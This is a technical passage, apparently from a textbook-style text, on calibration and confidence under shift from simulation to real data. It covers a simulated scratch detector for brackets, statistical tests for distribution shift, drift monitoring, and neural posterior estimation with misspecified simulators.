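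The kind of picture affects CLIP's calibration too. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP without further training averages 74.3% accuracy and an ECE of 4.43 points across ten benchmarks. On one of them, a set of satellite images, its accuracy is 63.8% and its ECE is 9.12 points. These results don't measure the step from renderings to photographs, so they can't be compared with the VisDA figures, but they do suggest that the type of image still matters despite CLIP's broad training. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* that fine-tuning can also pull CLIP's confidence away from its accuracy, particularly on classes that the fine-tuning left out. If the plant fine-tuned CLIP on rendered brackets, its engineers would have to measure calibration again.

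### Confidence when the pictures change

Experiments by Ovadia and colleagues suggest that checking calibration on the renderings would not be enough. They trained networks on the standard photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on copies of the test pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. They compared ordinary networks with several methods meant to give better estimates of uncertainty. With every method, both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased, and good calibration on the clean pictures did not usually carry over to the distorted ones. In a smaller experiment, they gave networks trained on handwritten digits pictures that contained no digits, and most methods still produced very confident answers.

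Some recent networks don't fit this pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the recent networks were *under*-confident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for the older Vision Transformer. On ImageNet-V2, a later set of photographs collected in the same way as the originals, the ECE of the older networks rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points, as Ovadia's results would suggest, but the ECE of the recent networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points.

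That fall in calibration error doesn't necessarily mean the networks handle unfamiliar pictures better. Hekler and colleagues explain that a change in the pictures tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy in every network they tested, and that the recent networks were underconfident on familiar pictures. Suppose a network is 80% confident and 90% accurate on familiar pictures, but 80% confident and 80% accurate on unfamiliar ones. Its confidence now matches its accuracy because it makes twice as many mistakes while its confidence stays the same. The engineers should therefore record whether confidence is above or below accuracy in each bin, and by how much.

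The advantage of the recent networks also disappeared in a more specialised setting. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four designs, two of them recent, on 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions, and then distorted the test pictures. Calibration error rose together with classification error in all four networks, as it had in the older work. They suspect that the recent networks were robust on ImageNet because of extensive training on similar photographs rather than because of their design, but they did not run experiments to separate the two explanations. A detector fine-tuned on a few thousand brackets is more like the skin classifiers than a general ImageNet network, so it seems safer to expect over-confidence until a test on real brackets shows otherwise.

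### How a network becomes confident and wrong

The roadside detector relied on a texture peculiar to its game engine, and the bracket detector could similarly come to rely on sharp edges if its training scratches are drawn too crisply. If the network can reach nearly perfect accuracy on the renderings by checking edges, training won't push it to use other features. It could then miss a real scratch with a soft edge and still be highly confident, so its confidence score wouldn't reveal the error.

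Perfect labels also push confidence up. The cross-entropy loss for one picture is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to its label. Suppose inspectors disagree about faint marks, so that one in ten pictures of a certain kind has the opposite label to the rest. A network that always assigns 99.9% to the more common label has an average loss of about 0.69 on these pictures, and one that assigns 90% has a loss of about 0.33, so training favours the lower confidence. The renderings have no such disagreement, so if the network can tell the two classes apart, the loss always falls a little further as confidence approaches 100%.

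Neither of these mechanisms requires the real picture to be very unusual. A classifier can also be highly confident about pictures that lie far from anything in its training set. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLU units, a very common type that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

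1. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, the whole network is just multiplication and addition, so its outputs change in straight lines as the input changes. The switching points divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, with one straight-line formula for each.
2. Take an input and multiply all its numbers by a larger and larger factor. The input travels outwards along a straight line. A straight line can't leave one of these regions and come back to it later, and there are only finitely many, so at some point the input enters a region that it never leaves.
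3. In that last region, each class has a score that rises or falls in proportion to the factor. Unless two classes happen to change at exactly the same rate, one of them pulls ahead, and its lead keeps growing.
4. The network converts scores into probabilities. With two classes and a lead of d, the leading class gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which approaches 100% as d grows.

For example, suppose the bracket detector looked only at the brightness of a streak, and the renderings covered brightnesses from 0 to 4. Suppose also that in the outermost region, which extends beyond the training range, the lead of "scratched" over "clean" is half the brightness minus 1. At a brightness of 4 the lead is 1, and the detector is 73% confident. At a brightness of 20 the lead is 9, and the detector is 99.99% confident, although it was never trained on a streak brighter than 4.

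Hein and colleagues point out that their proof is limited because pixels have a maximum brightness, so a real image can't be scaled up indefinitely. To test the effect of this limit, they scaled up images of random noise until the networks were 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into the permitted range. Networks with ordinary training were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

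Unscaled pictures gave more mixed results. A network trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, which are animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test pictures, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on noise. A network trained on handwritten digits did better, with an average confidence of 99% on digits and 46% on noise. High confidence is therefore poor evidence that a picture is familiar, although unfamiliar pictures don't always produce it. This overconfidence isn't inevitable in a classifier, since Hein and colleagues also prove that another type, the radial basis function network, spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes when the input is far from its training data.

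### Changing one factor at a time

Comparing a classifier's performance on renderings and photographs measures the gap but doesn't identify its cause. To find the cause, the engineers can build intermediate test sets, each simulated except for one real element.

Sensor noise is a good place to start. The engineers photograph a plain grey plate many times with the camera on the line, measure how the pixels fluctuate, and add similar fluctuations to the rendered test pictures. The scenes and labels stay the same, so any drop in performance comes from the noise. In *Towards Autonomous Grading In The Real World*, Miron, Ross and colleagues (2022) did something similar for a bulldozer controller, though for training rather than diagnosis. They added measurement errors, hidden patches and small stray piles to clean simulated height maps of the sand, to resemble what a real depth camera produces.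 A rule-based controller that worked very well on the clean maps failed badly on a real one-ninth scale model.

To measure the effect of backgrounds, the engineers can cut the brackets out of the renderings and paste them onto photographs of the empty line. Pasting leaves traces around the edges, so they should also paste some brackets back onto rendered backgrounds for comparison. Otherwise they may mistake the effect of pasting for the effect of the real background. To measure the effect of class frequencies, they need only the reweighting in the table above.

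The separate effects of the factors may not sum to their combined effect. Suppose the detector rejects 96% of scratched brackets in the plain renderings, 94% with real noise, 92% with real backgrounds, and 75% with both. Noise lowers the rate by 2 points if the engineers add it first, but by 17 if they add it after the backgrounds, so no single figure is the correct measure of its effect. It helps to test each factor alone and also to remove each one from the full combination, for instance by denoising the real photographs.

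A study from July 2026 shows both the value of this method and how it can run out of information. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, worked with agents that play the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. These agents choose actions, so they are not classifiers, but the procedure carries over. The score puts an agent on a scale set by two other players:

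score = (agent − random player) ÷ (average human − random player)

An agent that does no better than pressing keys at random therefore scores 0, and one that matches an average human scores 1.

Zhou and colleagues built three versions of the task. In the simulation, the agent receives the image directly from the game, which waits for each move. In the second version, a camera films the game on a monitor, but the game still waits. In the full system, the game runs on a separate computer without waiting, and the agent acts through an emulated keyboard that holds each key down for about a tenth of a second. They tested the simulation-trained agent in all three versions and trained a new agent in each of the other two. The table gives the average over the middle half of 100 games.

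| Version of the task | Agent trained in simulation | Agent trained in that version |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Real camera, game waits | 0.006 | 0.65 |
| Real camera and keyboard, game doesn't wait | 0.021 | 0.49 |

The camera alone was enough to ruin the simulation-trained agent's performance. Zhou and colleagues found only modest differences between the images, such as slight blur, lower brightness and some distortion, which wouldn't stop a person from playing. They put the total performance loss at 1160%, or 11.6 times the difference between a random player's score and an average human's.

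The results don't show how much the keyboard and the faster pace would lower this agent's score, because it is already about zero before they are added. The slightly higher score in the full system is within the margin of error. Measuring the effect of the keyboard and pace would require combining them with the clean simulated image, which the design doesn't include. The newly trained agents suggest that these changes may lower performance, since the one in the full system scored 0.49 against 0.65. But there was only one agent of each kind, so luck in training could explain part of the difference, and the full system changes the keyboard and the timing together.

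In another test, they moved the cropped area of the camera image up by five pixels and changed nothing else. The scores of the two agents trained on camera images fell from 0.65 and 0.49 to about 0.02. Training on real input had given these agents a prior nearly as narrow as the one from simulation, but centred on a particular camera position.

The bracket engineers could easily copy the second version by displaying their rendered brackets on a monitor and photographing them with the camera from the line. The scenes and labels would stay simulated, and only the camera would be real. The monitor would add some flicker and reflections, so any drop in accuracy would give an upper estimate of the camera's share of the gap. If accuracy didn't drop, that would almost rule out the camera as a cause.

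### What the real test set can miss

All of this depends on the labelled real pictures, and a small set supports fewer conclusions than people tend to draw. If the detector catches all 30 scratched brackets in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. It would have to catch all of about 300 scratched brackets before the engineers could conclude that the rate is no more than 1%. A test set of 1,000 brackets taken straight from the line would contain only about ten scratched ones, so it would give a fairly good estimate of the false alarm rate but a very poor one of the miss rate.

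Measuring calibration takes even more data. Suppose a perfectly calibrated detector is about 90% confident on every picture, and the engineers sort 300 pictures into 15 bins of 20. By chance alone, the accuracy in a typical bin will be about 5 points too high or too low. Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the sign of these errors, so they don't cancel, and the perfect detector gets an ECE of about 5 points. If a detector's ECE is 5 points on real pictures and 1 point on a huge simulated test set, the small size of the real test set could therefore explain the whole difference.

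Even a large test set can give a misleading measure of the gap. The VisDA photographs originally left out any object less than 70 pixels high or wide. When Peng and colleagues put the small and oddly shaped objects back, the accuracy of ResNeXt-152, a large network trained on the renderings, dropped from 41.21% to 26.28%. In a second set of real pictures, taken from YouTube videos, the same step added far fewer images and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The bracket engineers could unintentionally make the same kind of omission by discarding every bracket on which two inspectors disagree. This would remove the ambiguous pictures, where a wrong prior does the most harm. And if all the scratched brackets come from one worn die, 200 of them may be little more informative than a handful.

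Tuning a classifier on its test set also inflates its score. Peng and colleagues fixed in advance when to stop training one of their adapted networks, and it scored 58.37% on the YouTube pictures. They estimate that they could have reported around 80% by using the test scores to choose when to stop and by combining the best models. To discourage this, they gave researchers the COCO photographs for tuning and withheld the labels of the YouTube pictures, which were for the final test. Engineers at a plant with few real pictures will be tempted to use the same ones for tuning and testing, and will then overestimate how well their detector works.

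Even a large, varied and untouched test set covers only the weeks in which the engineers collected it. If the die wears out in April, a test from March can't reveal it. New labels take time, so between labelled tests the engineers have to rely on statistical checks that need only the pictures.

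## Detecting that deployment data differ from the simulation

A prior learned in simulation predicts what real data will look like, so engineers can compare its predictions with real data before anyone labels the data. Suppose a simulator trains a gripper on objects with varying friction, so that the chance of a grasp slipping is usually around 20% and almost never above 50%. On the real production line, a pressure sensor detects slips in nine of the first ten grasps. The engineers then need to judge whether this is bad luck or the prior is wrong.

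### The prior predictive check

To find out, the engineers draw a slip rate from the prior, simulate ten grasps at that rate, count the slips, and repeat this thousands of times. The counts follow the *prior predictive distribution*:

m(t) = ∫ p(t | θ) π(θ) dθ

Here θ is the slip rate, π is the prior and t is the number of slips. The p-value is the total probability of every result that is no more probable than the observed one:

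p = P( m(T) ≤ m(t_observed) )

A small p-value indicates *prior-data conflict*, meaning data that would be surprising if the prior were right. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, work through an abstract example with the same numbers, using a prior called Beta(5, 20). Nine slips in ten gives a p-value of 0.000117, so the prior is very hard to defend. One slip in ten is the most probable result of all, so the p-value is 1. (Evans and Moshonov print 0.74, apparently because they left out the observed result itself.)

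The same check works for the robot that expected an object at 0 and got a sensor reading of 10. If the prior and the sensor error both have a standard deviation of 1, readings should vary around 0 with a standard deviation of √2. A reading of 10 is about seven standard deviations out, with a p-value of roughly 1.5 in a trillion, while a reading of 0.1 has a p-value of 0.94. The posterior is equally wide for both readings, so its width doesn't reveal the conflict.

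Box (1980), in *Sampling inference, Bayes' inference, and robustness in the advancement of learning*, proposed using this distribution for criticism, and treated criticising a model and estimating its parameters as separate jobs. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, applied the formula to the whole data set at once. They pointed out that a small result then casts doubt on the model and the prior together, and does not show where the fault lies.

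Evans and Moshonov use different parts of the data to check the prior and the model. The number of slips contains all the information the grasps provide about the slip rate, so they use only that number to check the prior. They use the order of the slips to check the model. For example, a gripper might slip five times in a row and then hold five times in a row. If the grasps are independent, all 252 possible orders of five slips and five holds are equally likely, whatever the slip rate, and only two of them consist of one run of slips and one run of holds. The gripper's pads might be getting stickier as they warm up. In that case the model is misspecified, and changing the prior on a single fixed slip rate would not fix it. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, also advise checking the model first, since a poor model leads to unsound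 conclusions with any prior.

If the model passes its check and the prior fails, more data will eventually outweigh the prior, but this can be slow. After nine slips in ten grasps, the most probable slip rate in the posterior is still only 39%. If the gripper keeps slipping 90% of the time, it needs a little over 300 grasps to bring that estimate within five percentage points of the true rate. The engineers could also change the prior, though Evans and Moshonov warn that doing so just to remove the conflict is hard to justify scientifically. Nott and colleagues think the right response depends on the cause. If the engineers discover that someone typed the wrong friction value into the simulator, they are justified in correcting it. Such an error is worth finding even when the data already outweigh the prior, because the simulator may have used the same value elsewhere.

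A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. A flat prior, which treats every slip rate as equally likely, gives every count from 0 to 10 the same probability, so it can never fail the check. The p-value can also depend on how one summarises the data. Nott and colleagues use this dependence to design checks that are sensitive to particular faults in the prior. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) acknowledges that there is probably no definitive method.

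### Comparing two batches of pictures

The bracket detector's prior is spread over its weights, and no single count summarises a picture as well as the number of slips summarises ten grasps. The engineers can instead use a *two-sample test* to check whether a batch of renderings and a batch of real pictures could have come from the same population.

One such test uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it as the largest difference in average value between two populations that any function in a chosen family can produce. In practice, the engineers choose a measure of similarity k, called a kernel, and calculate:

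MMD² = average k within renderings + average k within real pictures − 2 × average k between the two

A common kernel is k = exp(−distance²/σ), which is 1 for identical pictures and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Suppose each picture is represented by the brightness of a streak, with values of 1 and 2 for two renderings and 3 and 4 for two real pictures, and σ is 2. The similarity is 0.61 between the two renderings and also between the two real pictures. The average similarity between a rendering and a real picture is 0.22, so MMD² is about 0.77.

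To judge whether 0.77 is large, the engineers split the four pictures into different pairs and recalculate. The only two other splits give −0.12 and −0.64. The original split has the highest value, but it would rank first one time in three by chance, so four pictures are too few to establish a difference. With five pictures from each source, there are 126 splits, and a p-value below 1% becomes possible.

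A kernel test depends heavily on the choice of kernel. Two photographs of the same bracket can differ in almost every pixel if the camera moves slightly, so comparing raw pixels measures the similarity between brackets poorly. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton note in *Failing Loudly* (2018) that kernel tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows and become computationally demanding with large batches.

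A network can learn what to compare. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Label every rendering 0 and every real picture 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to tell the two kinds apart.
4. Measure its accuracy on the pictures set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% that guessing would achieve.

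If the two populations are the same, the classifier's accuracy on n test pictures varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). An accuracy of 54% on 1,000 pictures is therefore 2.5 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 0.006. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier whose true accuracy is 54% has an 81% chance of passing the usual 5% significance threshold with 1,000 test pictures, but only about a 20% chance with 100. Pictures used for testing can't be used for training, which is why *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the method as unsuitable for small data sets. The method's advantage is that the engineers can look at the pictures the classifier most confidently labelled real, and perhaps see that they are all oily.

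This test may be too sensitive for the bracket plant, because a network could probably tell renderings from photographs by camera noise alone. Comparing this week's pictures with the real pictures from the last labelled test is more useful, because a difference then means that the line has changed since the engineers last measured the detector's errors.

### Testing the detector's own outputs

Rabanser and colleagues compared these approaches on two standard sets of small images (handwritten digits and CIFAR-10). They altered the test sets, for example by adding noise to the images, rotating them or removing examples of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change at 5% significance. The table gives the averages over all the changes.

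| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier's output probabilities, one test per class | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, one test per pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| New classifier trained to separate old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall was also one of the least computationally demanding. It compares the distribution of the probabilities that the classifier already produces for the old and new images. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. Testing ten classes gives ten chances of a false alarm, so each test uses a threshold ten times as strict.

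Comparing a classifier's outputs on simulated and deployment data should, in theory, detect label shift, which is a change in how often each class occurs. If the classifier distinguishes the classes well enough, such a change must alter its outputs. Rabanser and colleagues found that the method also worked for many other kinds of change, but it needed a lot of data to detect label shift. When they removed examples of one class, it detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000.

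A monitor that tests the detector's outputs can miss whatever the detector misses. If the detector classifies brackets with soft-edged scratches as clean with 99% confidence, they produce the same outputs as clean brackets, and even a thousand of them would leave the distribution of outputs looking normal.

### How many brackets it takes

The simplest output to monitor is the share of brackets the detector rejects. Suppose the engineers expect 5%, a round figure close to the 5.7% implied by their labelled test, and want to notice if it rises to 6%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of brackets they need is

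n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is 0.05, p₁ is 0.06, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% significance (two-sided) and 80% power. The top line comes to about 0.39 and the bottom line is 0.0001, so n is about 3,900.

A rise of one percentage point in the rejection rate could be serious. The detector rejects 75% of scratched brackets and 5% of clean ones, so if nothing else has changed, the share of scratched brackets must have risen by about 1.4 points, from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 40. If the engineers checked after only 500 brackets, they would have about a one in five chance of noticing the rise. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take only about 185 brackets, because the required number falls with the square of the difference.

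Even 3,900 is optimistic, because it is enough only if the expected 5% is known exactly and the brackets are independent. If the engineers estimated the 5% from an earlier batch, they need about 8,200 brackets in each batch. The brackets may also not be independent, since a worn die or a slipped lamp affects a whole run of them.

The formula assumes the data are tested only once, but engineers will want to test every day. At 5% significance, 20 daily tests have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing changes. One solution is to treat monitoring as a series of bets. The engineers start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet that the rejection rate is 6% instead of 5%. They multiply the stake by the likelihood ratio for each bracket, which is 6/5 if the bracket is rejected and 94/95 if it is accepted. If the rate is still 5%, the stake stays the same on average, and the chance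 that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the engineers look. If the rate was 6% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 3,000 brackets on average.

A fixed monitor works well only if the engineers correctly guessed what kind of change would occur. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) develops adaptive monitors that update this guess as data arrive. They still control the average time to a false alarm, at least approximately when the reference set is large. On three real data sets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm level.

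### Scoring one picture at a time

To check the individual bracket now under the camera, which batch tests can't do, engineers use an *out-of-distribution score*, a number meant to measure how much a single input differs from the training data. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, and engineers treat low confidence as a sign that the picture is unfamiliar.

But a classifier can become more confident as inputs get stranger, as the detector that used only brightness did. This score would therefore rate a streak far brighter than any in training as the most familiar. Other scores measure how far the network's internal features lie from those of the training pictures. This can help, but the network learned those features to separate drawn scratches from clean metal, so they may leave out what is strange about a real bracket.

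Researchers have tried to fix this overconfidence during training. Hein and colleagues penalise high confidence on artificial inputs far from the training data, and report that this works well without much loss of accuracy on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the classifier, and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the training data. These results give little reason to expect either method to help with a soft-edged scratch, which is close to the training data but still misleading.

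A recent comparison suggests that out-of-distribution scores for single pictures remain weak. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained networks to classify aerial photographs from one collection and tested them on the same kinds of scene from other collections. In the harder test, the accuracy of one network, ResNet-18, fell from 98% to 84%. They then tested six out-of-distribution scores. Given a random pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, a perfect score would always rate the unfamiliar one as stranger, and a useless score would do so half the time. The six scores did so 71% to 77% of the time. Thresholds that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified 83% to 88% of the other.

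These figures may slightly understate how well the scores work, since the network still classified most of the new photographs correctly and many of them presumably looked quite ordinary. Almansour and Tonguz also tested windows of 16, 32 and 64 photographs, using eight batch tests from two software libraries. Detection generally improved with larger windows, as expected, since many weak clues add up. The Cramér–von Mises test did well even with 16 photographs, while a test based on Hellinger distance did poorly with small windows. But the rankings varied with the network and the collection, and the detection rate covers only windows that had shifted, so it doesn't measure how often a test would raise a false alarm. The study is small, and Almansour and Tonguz say that their comparison mixes several causes of shift.

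Strict monitors have the opposite problem of raising too many alerts. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) tests a monitor that withholds automatic decisions on unfamiliar recordings. The monitor raised many alerts on recordings from other sources, as intended. But on one benchmark, AS5, alert rates stayed high even for detectors trained on that benchmark. The AS5 test recordings use different speakers and speech synthesisers from the training set, so they were arguably unfamiliar too, but someone would still have to deal with all the alerts.

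### False alarms and missed changes

A real difference between training and deployment data may not harm a model's performance. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects seen from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. They also detected a shift (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) between the standard training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers had long treated as a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this shift was also harmless.

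With enough data, a shift test will detect differences that don't matter. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticizes existing monitors for this and proposes one that looks for deterioration in the model instead, with guarantees that hold under certain assumptions about how the data change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the model's error has risen too far above its normal level. A less demanding approach, from Rabanser and colleagues, is to train a classifier to separate old pictures from new, then have a person label only the pictures it scores as most typical of the new batch. If the deployed model gets those right, the shift is probably benign.

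A harmful change can also leave the pictures exactly as they were, as concept shift does when the customer tightens the contract. Any test that uses only pictures will then raise an alarm 5% of the time, the same rate as if nothing had changed, however many pictures it uses.

A shift test can correctly report no change even when the training data were inadequate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) points out that deployment data can match the training data overall and still include many rare conditions that training barely covered. The paper instead estimates how much of the deployment data falls in poorly covered conditions, building on Good–Turing estimation. In its simplest form, if 30 of 1,000 brackets each show a combination of lighting, angle and surface that appears only once in the sample, about 3% of future brackets will show a combination that the sample doesn't contain.

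The check's most awkward failure occurs when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the robot's sensor has an error of 10 instead of 1, and again reads 10 when the robot expects 0. Readings should now vary with a standard deviation of about 10, so this one is unremarkable (p = 0.32). The robot's estimate moves only to about 0.1. The prior almost completely determines the estimate, but the check detects no problem with the prior.

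Two-sample tests have the same difficulty. Under label shift, the change in how often a given picture x appears is

q(x) − p(x) = [q(scratched) − p(scratched)] × [p(x | scratched) − p(x | clean)]

A picture with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally likely to come from a scratched or a clean bracket, so it becomes no more or less common when the scratch rate changes. Suppose the worn die raises the scratch rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 3. If the detector rejects 75% of scratched brackets and 5% of clean ones, as usual, about 20 brackets give an 80% chance of noticing the change. If poor lighting makes scratches and reflections look so similar that it rejects 12% of scratched brackets and 8% of clean ones, the same chance takes about 3,600 brackets. Until the change is noticed, the detector keeps interpreting faint streaks using a scratch rate that is too low by a factor of 33. A lamp that makes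 scratches look different from reflections would help more than waiting for more brackets.

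## Checking networks that learned inference from simulated data

The bracket detector got its prior by accident, from the mix of pictures its engineers happened to render, but other networks are given one deliberately. Scientists often have a simulator that turns a parameter, such as the infection rate of a disease, into data, such as daily case counts, and they want to infer the parameter from real data. Bayes' rule would do this, but it needs the probability of the data under each parameter value, which nobody can calculate for a complicated simulator. In *neural posterior estimation* (NPE), they instead train a network on simulated examples to produce the posterior directly.

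### From simulated pushes to a real one

Suppose a robot estimates the friction between an object and the floor by pushing the object and measuring how far it slides. Its engineers would train the network as follows:

1. Draw a friction value from the prior, for example any value between 0.4 and 0.8 with equal probability.
2. Simulate a push with that friction and record the distance, with a random measurement error of about 1 cm.
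3. Repeat this thousands of times, and train a network q(θ | x) that takes a distance x and gives a probability curve over friction θ. The loss for each example is −log q(θ | x), so the network does well when its curve is high at the friction value that produced the distance.
4. Push a real object, give the network the distance, and read off the posterior.

The average loss is lowest when the curve for each distance matches the spread of friction values that produced that distance in the simulations. That spread is the correct posterior if the data come from the simulator. When the data are more complicated than one distance, engineers usually add a summary network that condenses them into a short list of numbers. Once trained, the network can process any new observation almost instantly, which researchers call *amortised* inference.

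Step 1 builds the prior into the network's weights. Engineers can later reweight the network's answers for a different prior over the same range, but training never rewards an answer of 0.9, which is outside that range. Step 2 builds in the simulator's errors too. Suppose the simulated push starts every object at 2 metres per second, but the real push starts them at only 1.8. A real object with friction 0.5 then slides about 33 cm. In the simulator, objects slide that far when their friction is about 0.62, so the network's posterior is centred on 0.62 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, which puts the true value six standard deviations away. If the engineers combined a hundred pushes, the standard deviation would shrink to about 0.002, but the centre would stay at 0.62.

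The network did the inference correctly here, since an exact calculation with the same simulator would give the same answer. A different failure occurs when the real data look unlike any of the simulations, because training has not determined what the network should output for such data. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) compares such networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower method that explores the posterior by repeatedly calculating the probability of the data. Even when the simulator is wrong, MCMC settles on the parameter value that brings the simulator closest to reality.

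### A calibration check without real data

Engineers commonly test such a network with *simulation-based calibration*. They draw a friction value from the prior, simulate a slide, sample 99 values from the network's posterior, and count how many fall below the true value. If the posteriors are correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. If counts near 0 and 99 are too common over thousands of repetitions, the posteriors are too narrow.

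The network in the pushing example could pass this test perfectly, even though its real estimates are about 23% too high. The test uses the same simulator as the training and no real slides, so the result doesn't depend on how fast the real arm pushes. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* that such checks test the inference procedure, not the simulator.

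The test is still worth running, because many networks fail it. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) used a closely related measure called *expected coverage*, which is how often the true parameter falls inside the region to which the posterior gives, say, 95% probability. They tested NPE and several other methods on seven simulators, which modelled systems ranging from a queue of customers to colliding black holes, using between 1,024 and 131,072 training simulations. Even though they assumed that each simulator matched reality perfectly, every method was over-confident on at least one problem, usually more so when trained on few simulations.

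Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks raised coverage, though not always enough. Engineers can also widen the regions until coverage is right on simulated data. But coverage, like a classifier's calibration, can be perfect even if the network ignores the data and always returns the prior. Hermans and colleagues prefer posteriors that are too wide over ones that are too narrow, because the latter can lead scientists to rule out the true value.

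### What happens when the simulator is wrong

Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, tested these networks on data that the simulator would rarely or never produce. In their simplest task, the simulator draws 100 measurements with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, and reports their average and standard deviation. The "real" data contain extra noise. An exact calculation with this simulator would not depend on the reported standard deviation, which adds no information about the mean once the average is known.

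Extra noise with a standard deviation of 2 raised the standard deviation of the measurements to about 2.2, while the networks' training data rarely had standard deviations outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. NPE and a related method, which trains a network to approximate the simulator's likelihood, then gave posteriors that did not overlap. When Cannon and colleagues retrained the networks from new random starts, performance declined in a similar way each time, but the errors of any one network were unpredictable, so subtracting a fixed bias could not correct them.

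Their other tasks included a model of market volatility, with a burst of turbulence added to the data, and a standard artificial problem with five parameters. For each task, they transformed 50 simulated observations at five levels, the first being no change, and compared the networks' posteriors with the exact posteriors under the same wrong simulator. The comparison therefore measures only how badly the networks approximate the calculation they were supposed to learn, and leaves out the kind of error that the slow arm causes. As the mismatch grew, the posteriors generally became more over-confident, and separately trained networks differed more in how over-confident they were.

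Ensembles and a training method designed to make networks generalise better helped in some cases, but neither prevented every failure. A much cruder method often did better. It ran 100,000 simulations and kept the parameter values from the 1% whose results were closest to the observation. Its estimates stayed cautious on the simplest task and became only slightly over-confident on the five-parameter one, but it did poorly on market volatility. The method is probably robust partly because it can't extrapolate, since it returns only parameter values it has simulated.

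### Looking for a mismatch in the summaries

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) describes a warning for such cases that needs no real data during training. The method adds a term to the loss that pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard bell-shaped distribution. It then uses the maximum mean discrepancy to measure the distance between the summaries of real and simulated data, and gives a warning if that distance is larger than expected by chance.

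Schmitt and colleagues tested this on a model of how long people take to make simple decisions. The simulator assumed that everyone was paying attention, and they replaced 10% of the responses with fast guesses, slow responses caused by mind-wandering, or both. They compared the network's posterior with one from MCMC for the same model. In the table, larger numbers mean a bigger discrepancy.

| Responses | Error in the posterior | Mismatch in the summaries |
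|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10% slow | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| 10% fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| 10% fast | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The mismatch score and the error rise together here, but they don't always. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits 0 to 4 in a narrow range of styles had to infer a digit's style, such as its slant. In the version where the network was also given the digit's identity, unusual styles of familiar digits produced a mismatch of only 0.165 and a typical error of 0.896. The unfamiliar digit 9 produced a mismatch of 2.470, fifteen times as large, but a smaller error of 0.693. Both mismatches were well above the normal 0.026, so the score flagged both cases, but its size was a poor guide to how large the error would be.

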